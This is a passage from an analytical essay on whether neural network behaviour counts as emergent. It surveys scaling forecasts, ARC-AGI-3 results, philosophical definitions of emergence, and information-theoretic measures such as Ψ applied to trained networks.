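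Flat performance may also hide trends that cancel out. Wu and Lo (2024) divided test questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy ones rose, dipped and rose again. The average stayed flat while the two groups moved in opposite directions, and jumped once both were improving. Wu and Lo fitted a separate curve to each group and combined the curves into a forecast. On several tests, this predicted the jump better than a single S-shaped curve did. But they already had results from models past the jump when they developed the method, and most of their tests were multiple-choice.

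Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning models on a task makes the sudden gain in ability appear in smaller models. They fine-tuned small models on varying amounts of data, measured how far the gain shifted, and extrapolated to no fine-tuning. In some cases, the extrapolation correctly predicted whether a model trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability.

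These forecasts are better than the original definition of emergence would allow, but they do not provide a general method. Each was for a task researchers had already chosen and could score, so it could not reveal an ability nobody had thought to test. Similarly, researchers learn where a loss threshold lies only after some model has crossed it. If success varies between seeds, even a perfect forecast for one training run could give only a probability of success.

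### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Meanwhile, scores on new tests have risen very quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive, game-like environments whose rules players must work out for themselves, and humans can solve all of them. When the test was released in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

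The March and September results alone would look like a jump from almost nothing, but the July result makes the change look more like a steep climb. We can't learn much about scale from either pattern, because the results come from successive systems from two companies, not one design trained at several sizes. The systems' training data and methods may have changed along with their size, and no one has published the repeated runs that would separate these effects.

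GPT-6 Astra's results from the same day also depended heavily on the test conditions. Its score of 62.7% came from the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. A harness is the software that connects a model to the environments. On another harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. The difference of 37 percentage points is larger than the gain from July to September. This effect differs from the one Schaeffer and colleagues described, because a different harness changes what the model sees and therefore what it does, whereas they kept a model's outputs fixed and changed how those outputs were scored.

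## By which definitions is a trained network's behaviour emergent?

In research on scaling, "emergent" usually means that an ability appeared suddenly or that nobody could predict it from smaller models. Most philosophical definitions instead concern the relation between a whole and its parts, and some are much easier to meet than others. The mirror-symmetry network is small enough to check against each definition. Its 14 weights and three biases determine everything it does. The property to check is that its output is on for the eight symmetric patterns and off for the other 56.

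### More than the sum of its parts

The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt defines emergence by its opposite. A property is aggregative if the whole has it simply by adding up what the parts contribute, as the mass of a pile of stones is the sum of their masses. Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, gives four conditions for this:

1. Intersubstitution: rearranging the parts, or exchanging them for equivalent ones, leaves the property unchanged.
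2. Size scaling: adding or removing parts changes the property's value at most, not its kind.
3. Decomposition and reaggregation: dividing the system up and regrouping the pieces leaves the property unchanged.
4. Linearity: the parts neither help nor inhibit each other in producing the property.

A property that fails any of these conditions is emergent in Wimsatt's sense. The mirror-symmetry network fails all four.

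| Condition | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intersubstitution | Swap the first hidden unit's weights from the first two inputs | The symmetric pattern 0 1 0 0 1 0 now gives that unit a sum of 17.8, which switches the output off |
| Size scaling | Remove one hidden unit | The network misses 28 of the 56 asymmetric patterns |
| Decomposition and reaggregation | Split the first hidden unit into two, one for the three left inputs and one for the three right inputs | For the symmetric pattern 1 0 1 1 0 1, the left half has a sum of 21.4 and switches the output off |
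| Linearity | Starting from all zeros, turn on the first input and then the sixth | The output goes off and then comes back on |

Whether the behaviour is emergent depends on which property and which parts we choose. The number of patterns the network classifies correctly is not aggregative, though it looks so when we add the two hidden units in turn. With no hidden units the output is always on, which is right for 8 patterns. One hidden unit raises the total to 36 and the other raises it to 64, so each adds 28. But two copies of the same hidden unit still give only 36, because they respond to the same patterns. Wimsatt warns that properties often look aggregative only because nobody has tried the changes that would show otherwise.

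His own example is a chain of amplifiers. If each one multiplies its input by a fixed factor, the total amplification is the product of the factors, whatever their order. The linear network with slope w₂w₁ works in the same way. But real amplifiers have limited power, so their order can matter. Suppose one doubles its input up to a maximum output of 4, and another multiplies its input by 5 up to a maximum of 20. An input of 0.3 comes out as 3 in either order. An input of 3 comes out as 20 if the doubling amplifier is first and as 4 if it is last. A hidden unit's nonlinear function makes the order and grouping of operations matter in much the same way.

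The third condition is different from the re-aggregation of features, though the two sound alike. In Wimsatt's test, an analyst divides a system into parts and regroups them to see whether a property stays the same. When a network re-aggregates features, a later layer combines the outputs of an earlier one to compute something new. Re-aggregation is useful only if the network fails Wimsatt's condition. If regrouping never made a difference, the network could merge its layers into one without losing anything, as a purely linear network can.

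A property can fail all four conditions without being novel. Grosse's exclusive-or network also fails them, although a person chose every number in it. Swapping the thresholds of its two hidden units keeps the output off for every input, and removing the "both" unit turns exclusive-or into "at least one". Splitting the "at least one" unit into one unit per input makes the output wrong when both inputs are on. The effect of each input also depends on the other.

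Wimsatt accepts this consequence. One of his standard examples of emergence is an electronic oscillator, which an engineer can build from a few components that do not oscillate by themselves. The engineer can use a theory of the circuit to derive the oscillator's frequency from the properties of those components. In *Aggregativity* (1997), he argues that most scientists call a property emergent if it depends on how the parts are organised. Such a property can still be explained through the parts. By this definition, the mirror-symmetry network has emergent behaviour, as does almost every machine.

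### Derivable only by simulation

Mark Bedau's definition in *Weak Emergence* (1997) is more demanding. He describes an "innocent" form of emergence found in several sciences of complexity, including connectionist modelling, as neural network research was often called. A large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if someone can derive it from the system's small-scale rules and external conditions, but only by simulation.

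Baker explains in *Emergence and Simulation* that many of Bedau's examples come from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The rule is simple, but often the only known way to find out what a starting pattern will become is to apply the rule step by step.

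The trained mirror-symmetry network does not meet this definition, because its behaviour has a short derivation. Matching pairs of inputs cancel, while mismatched pairs contribute amounts in the ratio 1:2:4, which cannot cancel because the largest is always greater than the others combined. The same argument would work for a 20-input network whose weights doubled from pair to pair, so nobody would need to run it on all 1,048,576 possible input patterns.

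The outcome of training is a better candidate. Rumelhart and colleagues' run involved 1,425 sweeps through 64 patterns, or 91,200 forward and backward passes, and nobody has a formula for the final weights from a particular random start. Some facts about the result may still be predictable without running the training, as the 1:2:4 ratio is if training favours small weights. But we cannot use that tendency to predict which pair of inputs will get the largest weights, or whether a given run will succeed. In the re-run by cybertronai, both varied with the starting weights.

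Other networks differ in the same respect. In the deep linear networks that Saxe and colleagues analysed, a formula gives the strength of each mode at any point in training, so nobody needs to simulate the steps. The modular-addition network looked inscrutable until Nanda and colleagues worked out that it uses rotations. A trigonometric identity then explained why it gives the right answers.

*Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection by Wilson (2013) and others that Bedau's notion is only epistemic, that is, about what we can work out rather than what the system is like. Rumelhart and colleagues had not thought of the 1:2:4 solution before they saw the trained weights. If "only by simulation" means that nobody knows a shortcut, the network's behaviour stopped being emergent when the researchers understood it, although nothing in the network had changed.

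Bedau intended the other reading, on which a behaviour is weakly emergent only if no shorter derivation exists, whether or not anyone has looked for one. Weak emergence is then a fact about the system, but anyone who claims it has to show that there is no such derivation. Nobody has shown this for the training of the mirror-symmetry network, let alone for a large language model.

### Not deducible even in principle

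The philosopher David Chalmers set a much higher standard in his 2006 essay *Strong and Weak Emergence*. He calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if it arises from a lower level but truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about that level.

No behaviour of the mirror-symmetry network is strongly emergent, because all of it can be deduced from low-level facts. The output can be calculated from the 17 numbers and the input pattern using multiplication, addition and the logistic function, and 64 forward passes give the network's answer to every possible input. The training run can likewise be deduced from the starting weights, the examples and the learning rule. A language model's behaviour can also be deduced, though this takes vastly more arithmetic. If the model picks its next word using random numbers, those numbers are further low-level facts from which the choice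 follows.

Chalmers thought consciousness was the one clear case of strong emergence, because even complete knowledge of the physical facts would not let us deduce that experience exists. McClelland (2010), in *Emergence in Cognitive Science*, describes this view differently, as holding that consciousness arises in too complex a way for science ever to understand. Complexity alone would only make the deduction difficult. McClelland leans towards the view that science can explain consciousness as it can other large-scale properties. Neither view gives a reason to think that a network's outputs fail to follow from its weights, since the dispute is about experience.

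### New inferences, concepts and things

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, distinguishes three kinds of emergence. In *Conceptual Emergence and Neural Networks*, a post about his 2016 book on the subject, he applies them to different relations:

- In inferential emergence, consequences emerge from a representation through reasoning. Bedau's weak emergence is of this general type, since it depends on how one can derive a result.
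- In conceptual emergence, understanding a phenomenon or representing it effectively requires a new set of concepts.
- In ontological emergence, something new in the world emerges from something else, whatever anyone knows or says about it.

The mirror-symmetry network has some inferential emergence in a loose sense. It takes some reasoning to see that its 17 numbers detect symmetry, though the short derivation shows that the reasoning is not hard.

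Conceptual emergence fits better. The concepts "mirror-image pair" and "place value" do not appear in a list of weights, but they let us explain in a few sentences how the network treats all 64 patterns. Only "place value" came from studying the trained network, since the designers had already used mirror symmetry to choose the targets. The gain in understanding is real but modest, because both concepts were familiar long before the network existed.

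The case for ontological emergence is weak. Humphreys argues that ontological emergence has to be a process in time, in which one thing comes from another. Consciousness aside, he agrees with sceptics that a whole never emerges ontologically from parts that exist at the same moment. Training is a process in time, and it gives the network a new ability. But the trained network still has the same units, which add and multiply by the same rules. Only the weights have changed. To call this ontological emergence, we would have to count every new arrangement of old parts as a new kind of thing.

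### The argument from compositionality

Humphreys used convolutional networks to show how an appearance of emergence can disappear. His argument has the following steps:

1. These networks have many typical features of a system with emergence. Each layer contains new representations, which depend on the previous layer but which we can describe independently of it.
2. The success of early networks was hard to understand, because their inner representations were implicit (it takes a transformation to find out what they refer to) and opaque (people could not interpret them).
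3. The method of Zeiler and Fergus maps the representations back to pixels, where people can interpret them.
4. The resulting pictures show that each layer's representations are composed from those of the layer before. Pixels make up edges, and edges make up combinations of edges.
5. Once we know how each layer's representations come from the last, nothing about the relation between them remains mysterious.

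He concludes that this compositionality undermines the original impression that the processes are emergent. That conclusion depends on the fifth step, which he leaves mostly implicit.

To illustrate the third step, Humphreys compares the hidden layers to a sinogram, the raw data of a medical scanner. Most people cannot interpret a sinogram until a known mathematical operation turns it into an image of the body. That operation exactly inverts a well-understood process, whereas the method of Zeiler and Fergus is approximate. Humphreys was unsure whether the interpretable pictures were artefacts of the method. Later work reduces this concern for at least some features. Olah and colleagues set the weights of a curve detector by hand, from their account of how such detectors work, and it behaved much like the trained ones.

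The weak reading of the fourth step is that a later layer computes its features from earlier features, which is true of every layered network by construction. The strong reading is that the earlier features are components of the later ones. This is an empirical claim that holds for some features, such as InceptionV1's car detector, but not for others, such as the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

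Distributed features are a reason not to look for the composition in individual units, but they count only weakly against the argument itself. Superposition can spread a car feature over units that mainly respond to dogs, so that no single unit represents the car that a later feature is supposed to contain. Composition can still hold for directions in the layer's activity. In the earlier example of three features stored in two units, when a car and a dog occur together, the later unit for cars receives 1 from the car and −0.5 from the dog. This interference makes the features harder to find and less reliable, but we can still account for everything the later unit receives.

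In a comment under the post, Humphreys mentions some evidence against stable composition. Covering part of an object can make a network fail suddenly, although people are good at recognising partly hidden objects. He adds that failure of compositionality is not sufficient for emergence. We have less reason to see something emergent in a network if its features are compositional, but we still need a separate reason to call it emergent if they are not, since a network that relied on unrelated shortcuts would not be compositional either.

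Where the argument succeeds, the relation between layers is not a brute fact, but new concepts remain useful. We still need the word "curve" to describe the network even when we know how edges combine into one. Humphreys suspected that features in image networks match our concepts partly because people chose the training labels. He thought a more interesting case would be a network trained without labels whose features were compositional, matched no existing word and still had a stable interpretation. The high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 come close, since people had no name for them, but that network was trained with labels.

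### The argument from nonlinearity

The philosopher Vladimír Havlík reaches the opposite conclusion in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*. His argument starts from the simplicity of the units:

1. Each unit performs simple arithmetic, and no unit has the abilities of the whole network.
2. Because the units are nonlinear, their joint behaviour is not just the sum of their separate contributions.
3. The result of training is extremely sensitive to the starting weights.
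4. We therefore have no analytical way to derive the network's abilities from the behaviour of its units, or the behaviour of its units from its abilities.
5. The abilities become known only when training actually produces them. This resembles Bedau's underivability except by simulation, though Havlík prefers the word "realisation".

He infers that the abilities are emergent in the same way as large-scale properties in physics, chemistry and biology.

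The first two steps establish little by themselves, because no single unit in the hand-made exclusive-or network can compute exclusive-or, and that network also depends on nonlinear units. The steps show that a network is not an aggregate in Wimsatt's sense, and the idea that emergence involves non-aggregativity is an old one. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article *Emergent Properties* recounts that John Stuart Mill argued in 1843 that the behaviour of living beings involves a failure of aggregativity or linearity among their elements.

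For the third step, Havlík cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen (2021), who found that changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ could have the same effect as starting again from random weights. He compares this with weather models, in which tiny differences grow until the forecasts have nothing in common.

But replacing the starting weights often makes little difference to what a network can do. Image networks with different random starts learn to recognise the same categories, and curve detectors appear in several of them. Sensitivity of this kind makes the individual weights hard to predict, while the ability may be quite easy to predict. There are exceptions, such as the mirror-symmetry network, where the starting weights decide whether training succeeds. Even then, sensitivity is compatible with exact calculation. Someone who knows the starting weights to the last digit and repeats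 the same arithmetic gets the same network. (Havlík notes that hardware can introduce small differences in rounding, but those differences are also physical facts that a full calculation could include.)

The fourth step is too strong as a general claim. People have derived the abilities of the mirror-symmetry and modular-addition networks from their weights, and have found rules that account for part of Othello-GPT's behaviour. Nobody has done this for a whole language model. Havlík may be right that nobody ever will, but he does not prove it. He points out that even the reduction of thermodynamics to the mechanics of particles is disputed, partly because physicists must get some quantities from experiments on the large-scale system. The comparison is imperfect, since researchers with access to a network can read every weight exactly.

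The fifth step supports weak emergence, mainly for the process of training. Havlík sometimes suggests a stronger kind, as when he describes emergent phenomena in general as a new order of existence with its own laws. His argument cannot support that for networks, because he accepts that a trained network with fixed weights is deterministic. We can compute every step from the input to the answer, so the network's abilities can be deduced from its weights, even if there is no shorter route.

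### Approximate rules and predictive capacity

Psychologists have used "emergence" for a different purpose. McClelland, who worked on distributed representations with Hinton and Rumelhart, contrasts emergence with the view that minds work by applying explicit rules to symbols. He proposes that rules, categories and stages of development approximately describe what many simple processes do together.

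One of his examples is a network that Rumelhart first described at a conference in 1983. Its units stood for properties of rooms, and its connections reflected which properties tend to occur together. When the researchers activated "oven", the network settled into a state in which other kitchen properties were also active, although no part of it stored a description of a kitchen. It could also represent unusual combinations, though a sofa fitted into a bedroom more easily than into a kitchen or bathroom.

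Another example is the English past tense. On one view, speakers apply a rule to regular verbs and look up the exceptions in memory. McClelland argues that "kept" and "said" do not fit this division, because they are close to the regular pattern and seem to benefit from that closeness. A single network that learns both kinds of verb would produce such intermediate cases naturally. Other researchers still defended separate mechanisms when he wrote, and he acknowledged that critics had found shortcomings in the earliest network models.

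This claim is easier to test than a general claim that the mind is emergent, because an account with two mechanisms and an account with one network can predict different response times, errors or effects of brain damage. McClelland thinks that even with a successful model, researchers might specify the starting weights, the learning rule and every training example and still not fully understand the patterns that result. Havlík treats this as close to certain.

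Kim (2024), in *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?*, writes from a legal perspective and worries that talk of emergence encourages people to see a mind or a personality in a machine. She looks for a counterpart in a neural network to each of the usual characteristics of complex systems. The interacting elements are numbers, the rules of interaction are the operations of the training algorithm, and nonlinearity comes from the activation functions. The emergent property is the capacity to produce predictions for new data, which no single unit has.

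Some of the matches are better than others. Kim lists adaptation to the environment, because a trained network can go on learning from new data. It can do this if someone continues the training, but not while its weights stay fixed. Almost any device built from parts could pass the comparison with the brick.

Kim concludes that a network's predictive capacity is weakly emergent and that we can explain it fully by the network's elements and their interactions. She rejects strong emergence, which she describes as new causal powers that act from the top down. Her definition of weak emergence is much less demanding than Bedau's, because it requires only that the capacity arise from the organisation of the parts, even if it is easy to derive. She also infers, with little argument, that whatever determines the capacity also explains it. The numbers inside a language model do determine its answer,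 but a list of billions of multiplications would not tell most people why it gave that answer. Her legal point does not depend on this inference. If a network's capacities come entirely from its elements and its training, calling them emergent is no evidence of agency, and lawyers still have to trace the human decisions behind them.

### Disagreements about facts and about words

Much of the apparent conflict between these accounts comes from their definitions. Wimsatt and Humphreys could agree about every weight in a curve detector and about how it combines shorter segments. Wimsatt would still call the result emergent because it depends on how the segments are arranged, while for Humphreys it no longer seems emergent once we see how the parts compose the whole. No experiment could decide between them, because both expect the network to behave in the same way.

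The dispute between Havlík and Kim over reduction is also partly verbal. Both accept that a network can do things its units cannot, that it is deterministic once its weights and any random choices are fixed, and that no mysterious force is involved. Kim calls the network's abilities reducible because the parts determine them, while Havlík calls them irreducible because nobody can derive them analytically from the parts. *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience* observes that philosophers disagree about what counts as an explanation, and therefore about what it takes to reduce one thing to another.

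This disagreement involves a factual question about whether a given ability has a derivation much shorter than running the network. The answer can differ between abilities of the same model. Researchers can show that a derivation exists by finding one, as they did for modular addition. A failed search is weaker evidence that none exists, because a better method may succeed later. Two separate factual questions are whether the outcome of a training run can be predicted with less computation than the run itself, and whether a particular feature is composed of earlier ones. The dispute over the past tense is also factual, but it concerns people. A network that learns the verbs shows that the task does not require explicit rules, but it does not show that speakers do without them.

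## Does training give a network a new level of description?

Deriving a network's output in far fewer steps than running it usually requires new variables. For the modular-addition network, these variables are positions on a few circles. The positions contain far less detail than the activities of 512 hidden units, but they are enough to explain the network's answers. Krakauer and colleagues (*Philosophical Transactions A*, 2026) treat such variables as the minimum requirement for emergence.

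### Screening off the details

A coarse-graining has to screen off the finer detail, which means that once we know the coarse variables, knowing the individual activities as well does not improve our prediction. If V stands for the coarse variables, X for the full activity of the network and Y for its behaviour, the requirement is

P(Y | V, X) = P(Y | V)

The mirror-symmetry network comes very close to meeting it. If its weights had an exact 1:2:4 ratio, the sum of the weighted inputs, measured in units of the smallest weight, would always be a whole number from −7 to 7. The 64 input patterns would then reduce to 15 sums, and the output would depend only on the sum, being on when it is zero and off otherwise.

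Nanda and colleagues came close to a direct test in the modular-addition network. They replaced hidden activities with simple formulas, which discarded any detail the formulas didn't capture, and the loss barely rose.

The variables have to be inside the network, or the requirement would be too easy to meet. The short description "on for symmetric patterns" predicts the output of any network that has learned the task, whatever its hidden units do. Even with internal variables, the criterion is necessary but not sufficient. Krakauer and colleagues point out that every engineered system has to screen off irrelevant detail. A calculator, for example, gives the same sum whatever its individual electrons are doing.

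### Five conditions

Krakauer and colleagues think the term typically applies when at least some of five conditions hold. The table lists the conditions and some of the neural network evidence they find most promising.

| Condition | What it requires | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding more components of the same kind produces a new internal organisation with a short description | A language model whose loss fell as it acquired syntactic structure |
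| Criticality | A rapid change, like a phase transition, leads to such an organisation | A convolutional network whose learned weights changed their statistical form |
| Compression | The system uses its own compressed representation to work more accurately or efficiently | The board in Othello-GPT |
| Novel bases | The system finds a small "alphabet" of elements for encoding regularities | Units for abstractions in transformers |
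| Generalization | Abilities from one task help to solve different ones | Language models that extrapolate numerical time series without further training |

In their criticality example, Krakauer and colleagues apply the criterion to double descent, in which the error on new examples falls, rises and falls again as a model grows. They do not count this as emergence, because simple linear regression can do the same. But they cite work in preparation by Guth and Ménard, who found that the peak in the error coincided with a change in the spectrum of a convolutional network's weights, from an exponential form to a power law. Krakauer and colleagues accept this as an emergent capability because the internal organisation changed too. That seems generous, because a change in the spectrum does not by itself provide a set of variables that predicts behaviour.

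They are stricter about Othello-GPT. They see only weak evidence that the network's internal representation of the board causes its predicted moves, although changing that representation did change the moves as expected. They also reserve "emergent intelligence" for systems that use coarse-grainings to solve a broad range of problems with little effort, and consider it unproven in language models.

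### Knowledge-out and knowledge-in

Quartz produces a voltage when squeezed. The effect comes from many silicon and oxygen atoms that all follow the same simple laws, and no one designed or selected the atoms to produce it. Krakauer and colleagues call this "knowledge-out" emergence, because a complicated result comes out of simple ingredients.

In a "knowledge-in" system, such as an organism, an economy or a language model, much of the complexity comes from the environment. Evolution or learning adjusts the components individually, so, unlike atoms, they are no longer interchangeable. Such a system can still have emergent properties. Birds in a flock, for example, keep their distance, match their neighbours' direction and stay together, and the flock as a whole avoids obstacles.

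The distinction affects what counts as evidence. If quartz does something complicated, the complexity must have arisen from its organisation, but a language model may do something complicated because its training text already contained the pattern. In the extreme case, a model would have an internal counterpart for every detail of its data and compress nothing. For knowledge-in systems, Krakauer and colleagues therefore ask for descriptions of both the local mechanism and the global property that depends on it.

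### Is training just engineering?

Krakauer and colleagues object to calling trained behaviour emergent mainly because training may amount to programming. Engineered systems have coarse-grained variables, but we rarely call them emergent, because someone designed them to produce a particular result. Training also adjusts every weight towards a chosen result. Neural networks can approximate almost any function, so a language model's training text may in effect have programmed its abilities. If extensive training programs a property in this way, they argue, we would hardly call it emergent. A sudden improvement would not change this, since an ordinary program may also do nothing useful until someone adds the last loop.

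Gmeiner (2018), in *Properties of Persistent Mutual Information and Emergence*, makes a related claim, that learning in a neural network is "nothing else than an optimization" of a function with many variables. Because the weight changes can be calculated exactly, he argues, training does not produce a strong form of emergence, in which a new property could not be predicted even in principle. He still calls a trained network's ability to classify objects weakly emergent, in a sense taken from the philosopher Achim Stephan. This requires only that the system is physical, that no part has the ability alone, and that the ability depends on the parts and their relations.

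Optimisation does not by itself rule out emergence in Krakauer and colleagues' sense either. Their examples of knowledge-in emergence include visual cells that respond in opposite ways to a spot and its surroundings, and they give the maximisation of information between cells as the local mechanism for this pattern. Optimisation is a more convincing objection when the property in question was its target. Designers who set a target for a network's output specify that output but may leave the internal organisation open.

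### What the loss leaves open

The symmetry task shows that two networks can classify the same patterns correctly in different ways. A lookup table in Rosenblatt's style could replace the trained network, using eight hidden units that each recognise one symmetric pattern and switch the output on. It would also classify all 64 patterns correctly, but nothing in it would correspond to the sum that ranges from −7 to 7. For rows of 20 inputs, the lookup table would need 1,024 hidden units, while the place-value method would still need two.

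This comparison is not quite a fair test of the objection, because Rumelhart and colleagues gave their network only two hidden units, which ruled out the lookup table in advance. The modular-addition network could use either method. With the same architecture and training examples, it had a low training loss both when it memorised the answers and when it later computed them by rotation. Weight decay favoured the rotations, so the designers' choices did influence the result, but weight decay penalises large weights without specifying that the network should use rotations.

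The engineering objection therefore counts against calling the network's correct answers to its training sums emergent, but not against calling the circles emergent. The circles are still a case of knowledge-in, because modular addition is itself circular and the network found a representation that reflects this.

### Causal emergence and Ψ

Researchers who study networks whose algorithm they have not worked out need a more general test. One approach is to measure causal emergence. Erik Hoel and colleagues introduced the idea in 2013 for cases in which coarse variables have more causal power than fine ones, judged by hypothetical interventions on the system. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, thought the assumptions behind that approach rarely held in practice and proposed a version that works with recorded data. Their practical measure is

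Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σᵢ I(Xⁱₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here I(A; B) is the mutual information between A and B, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A variable that perfectly predicts a fair coin toss has one bit of mutual information with it.

- Vₜ is a coarse feature at time t, calculated from the state of the system's parts.
- I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) measures how well the feature predicts its own next value.
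- Xⁱₜ is the state of part i, and I(Xⁱₜ; Vₜ₊₁) measures how well that part alone predicts the feature's next value.
- The sum adds up these individual predictions over all the parts.

If Ψ is positive, the feature predicts its own future better than the separate contributions of the parts do when added together. The clearest case is a parity example from Rosas and colleagues. Two units are each 0 or 1 at random, but whether they are equal or different stays the same from one step to the next. The relation therefore predicts itself perfectly, although neither unit alone predicts anything about it. The table compares this case with two others.

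| What persists over time | Prediction by the feature | Sum over the parts | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The relation between two otherwise random units | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 |
| One bit that ten units all copy | 1 bit | 10 bits | −9 |
| The relation between two units, plus one bit that three other units copy | 2 bits | 3 bits | −1 |

The last system contains everything that made the first one emergent, but Ψ is negative because the sum counts the copied bit three times. A negative value is therefore inconclusive, although a positive one is enough to show causal emergence.

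Rosas and colleagues applied the measure to the Game of Life. They recorded which kinds of stable or moving structure were on a 225-cell grid before and after a collision. The mutual information between the earlier and later structures was 0.99. Ψ was 0.58, so the individual cells together accounted for the remaining 0.41.

With observational data like this, "causal" means only that one thing helps to predict another. The measure also differs from Krakauer and colleagues' criterion. It compares the feature with each part separately, not with the complete state. The complete state always predicts at least as well as the feature, because the feature is calculated from it, so a positive Ψ does not show that the finer detail is unnecessary. Ψ also concerns the feature's own future, which may have little to do with the system's behaviour.

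The result also depends on which parts we choose. We can describe the pair of random units just as completely by giving the state of one unit and whether the other agrees with it. If we treat these two facts as the parts, one of them predicts the feature perfectly and Ψ falls from 1 to 0. This matters for neural networks because their features often correspond to directions in the activity of many units. A feature that looks emergent relative to the units may be a single part in another, equally complete description.

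### A reservoir with a trained bottleneck

Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, tracked Ψ while training a small network. Its main part is a reservoir of 500 units whose random connections stay fixed, like those into Rosenblatt's association units. The reservoir units also receive each other's earlier activity, so they keep a trace of past inputs. A trained layer, the bottleneck, combines their activities linearly into a few values, and a linear readout uses these values to predict the next input.

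The inputs came from systems with three changing variables, such as the chaotic Lorenz system. Each sequence used a different random rotation to turn a system's three variables into ten noisy input values. Rajpal and Goodman trained the network on three systems, then tested it on new rotations of those systems and on three other systems.

Without the bottleneck, the network fitted its training data but did not generalize to either test. Performance was best with ten bottleneck units, the same as the number of inputs. This is surprising because a layer of that size does not restrict the predictions available to the network. Any linear readout from 500 units to ten outputs can pass through a layer of ten units. The benefit probably comes from how training finds the weights, which makes this another case where two solutions fit the training targets but only one generalizes.

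To calculate Ψ, Rajpal and Goodman took the reservoir units as the parts and the three main directions of activity in the bottleneck as the feature. The prediction error fell steadily during training, but Ψ fell at first and then rose to its highest value. Ψ ended higher on harder tasks.

Training could not have changed the reservoir's behaviour, because the bottleneck sends nothing back to it. What changed was the combination of reservoir activities that the bottleneck selected. In this network, training therefore supplied a new description of existing dynamics. (The bottleneck screens off the reservoir from the current prediction even before training, simply because the readout has no other input. Whether the bottleneck's present state predicts its next one is a separate matter, and that does depend on training.)

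To examine the link with generalization, Rajpal and Goodman separated the two terms of Ψ. After allowing for differences between the systems, they found that networks had lower prediction errors when the feature predicted itself well. They also found that, among networks with equal self-prediction, errors were lower when the individual units predicted the feature less well, meaning that the information was more widely distributed. These results are correlational, and part of the correlation is almost built into the task, since a network that tracks the underlying system well will tend to have a predictable feature and a low error. Rajpal and Goodman say it is unclear whether causal emergence is necessary for generalization.

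They found a similar dip and rise in recordings from two brain regions of eight rats learning a maze. Here the feature came from small networks trained separately on each session's recordings to predict the rats' position and velocity, so the result is indirect evidence about the brain's own variables.

### Networks that reach the same representation

A new level of description should also be fairly independent of the details below it. Water and oil have different molecules, but both flow according to the same equations. In a follow-up, Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, added a measure of this independence:

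Λ = 1 − I(θ; F(V) | ν) / I(θ; F(X) | ν)

The study varied the network's settings θ, such as the strength of the reservoir's connections, over 100 combinations. F(V) is the amount of information the learned representation carries about the true state of the system behind the inputs. F(X) is a set of summary statistics of the reservoir's activity. The condition ν means that the compared networks had the same input sequence and the same starting weights in the bottleneck. If the reservoir's activity carried 2 bits of information about the settings and the representation only 0.1, Λ would be 0.95. A value of 1 means that the representation carries no detectable information about the settings.

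Λ rose from about 0.78 to 0.96 on the training sequences and completed half of this rise by about epoch 8. Ψ reached its minimum by about epoch 10 and completed half of its later rise by about epoch 40. The lag between the two halfway points was about 32 epochs. Its exact length depends partly on how the halfway points are defined, because Λ's rise is measured from the start of training and Ψ's from its minimum.

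As controls, Rajpal and Goodman trained matching networks on targets in scrambled order or on targets from a different sequence. Ψ also dipped in these networks but did not recover, and Λ levelled off at about 0.85. So the early changes occur even when there is nothing useful to learn about the sequence. The later rise in Ψ requires targets that follow from the inputs, so optimisation alone does not produce it. This fits a knowledge-in system, where the new organisation comes from structure in the data.

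The follow-up also weakens the earlier paper's comparison between the rise in Ψ and grokking. The error fell steadily on new rotations and unfamiliar systems as well as on the training data, so generalization was not delayed.

Λ, or parameter-space compression, compares how much the representations encode but not what they encode, so it supports a narrower conclusion than its name might suggest. If one network tracked the first two variables of a system and another tracked the last two equally well, Λ could fail to distinguish them.

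### What a rising Ψ means

Ψ was negative throughout the follow-up, so the experiment never met the condition that guarantees causal emergence. Rajpal and Goodman interpret only relative changes in Ψ, and explain that the sum over 500 units counts shared information many times. They corrected for information shared by pairs of units, but not for information shared by larger groups.

The size of the change also suggests that it comes mainly from this sum. Networks with true targets gained about 115 nats (166 bits) more in Ψ than the controls. If self-prediction accounted for the whole difference, each of the representation's three values would have to predict its successor with about 55 more bits of precision, which is more than ordinary computer arithmetic provides. Spread over the sum, the difference is only about 0.23 nats per reservoir unit.

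Even a relative increase can therefore be ambiguous. In the last example in the table of Ψ values, the feature combined the relation between two units with a bit that three other units copied, and Ψ was −1. If training removed the copied bit from the feature, Ψ would rise to 1, although the part that no single unit could predict would be unchanged.

In *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) show how much such double counting can matter. They studied simulated flocks of ten birds, with the flock's centre as the feature, and real schools of ten fish. Their simplest correction adds back the information that all ten animals share.

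| System | Uncorrected Ψ | Corrected Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid flock | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Flexible flock | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Fish schools | −0.01 | 0.98 |

The full correction reversed the original order, so that the rigid flock scored higher than the flexible one. Comparisons between systems can therefore depend on the correction, and so may comparisons of one network at two stages of training. Those who raised this criticism include Rosas and Mediano, who created Ψ, and Rajpal.

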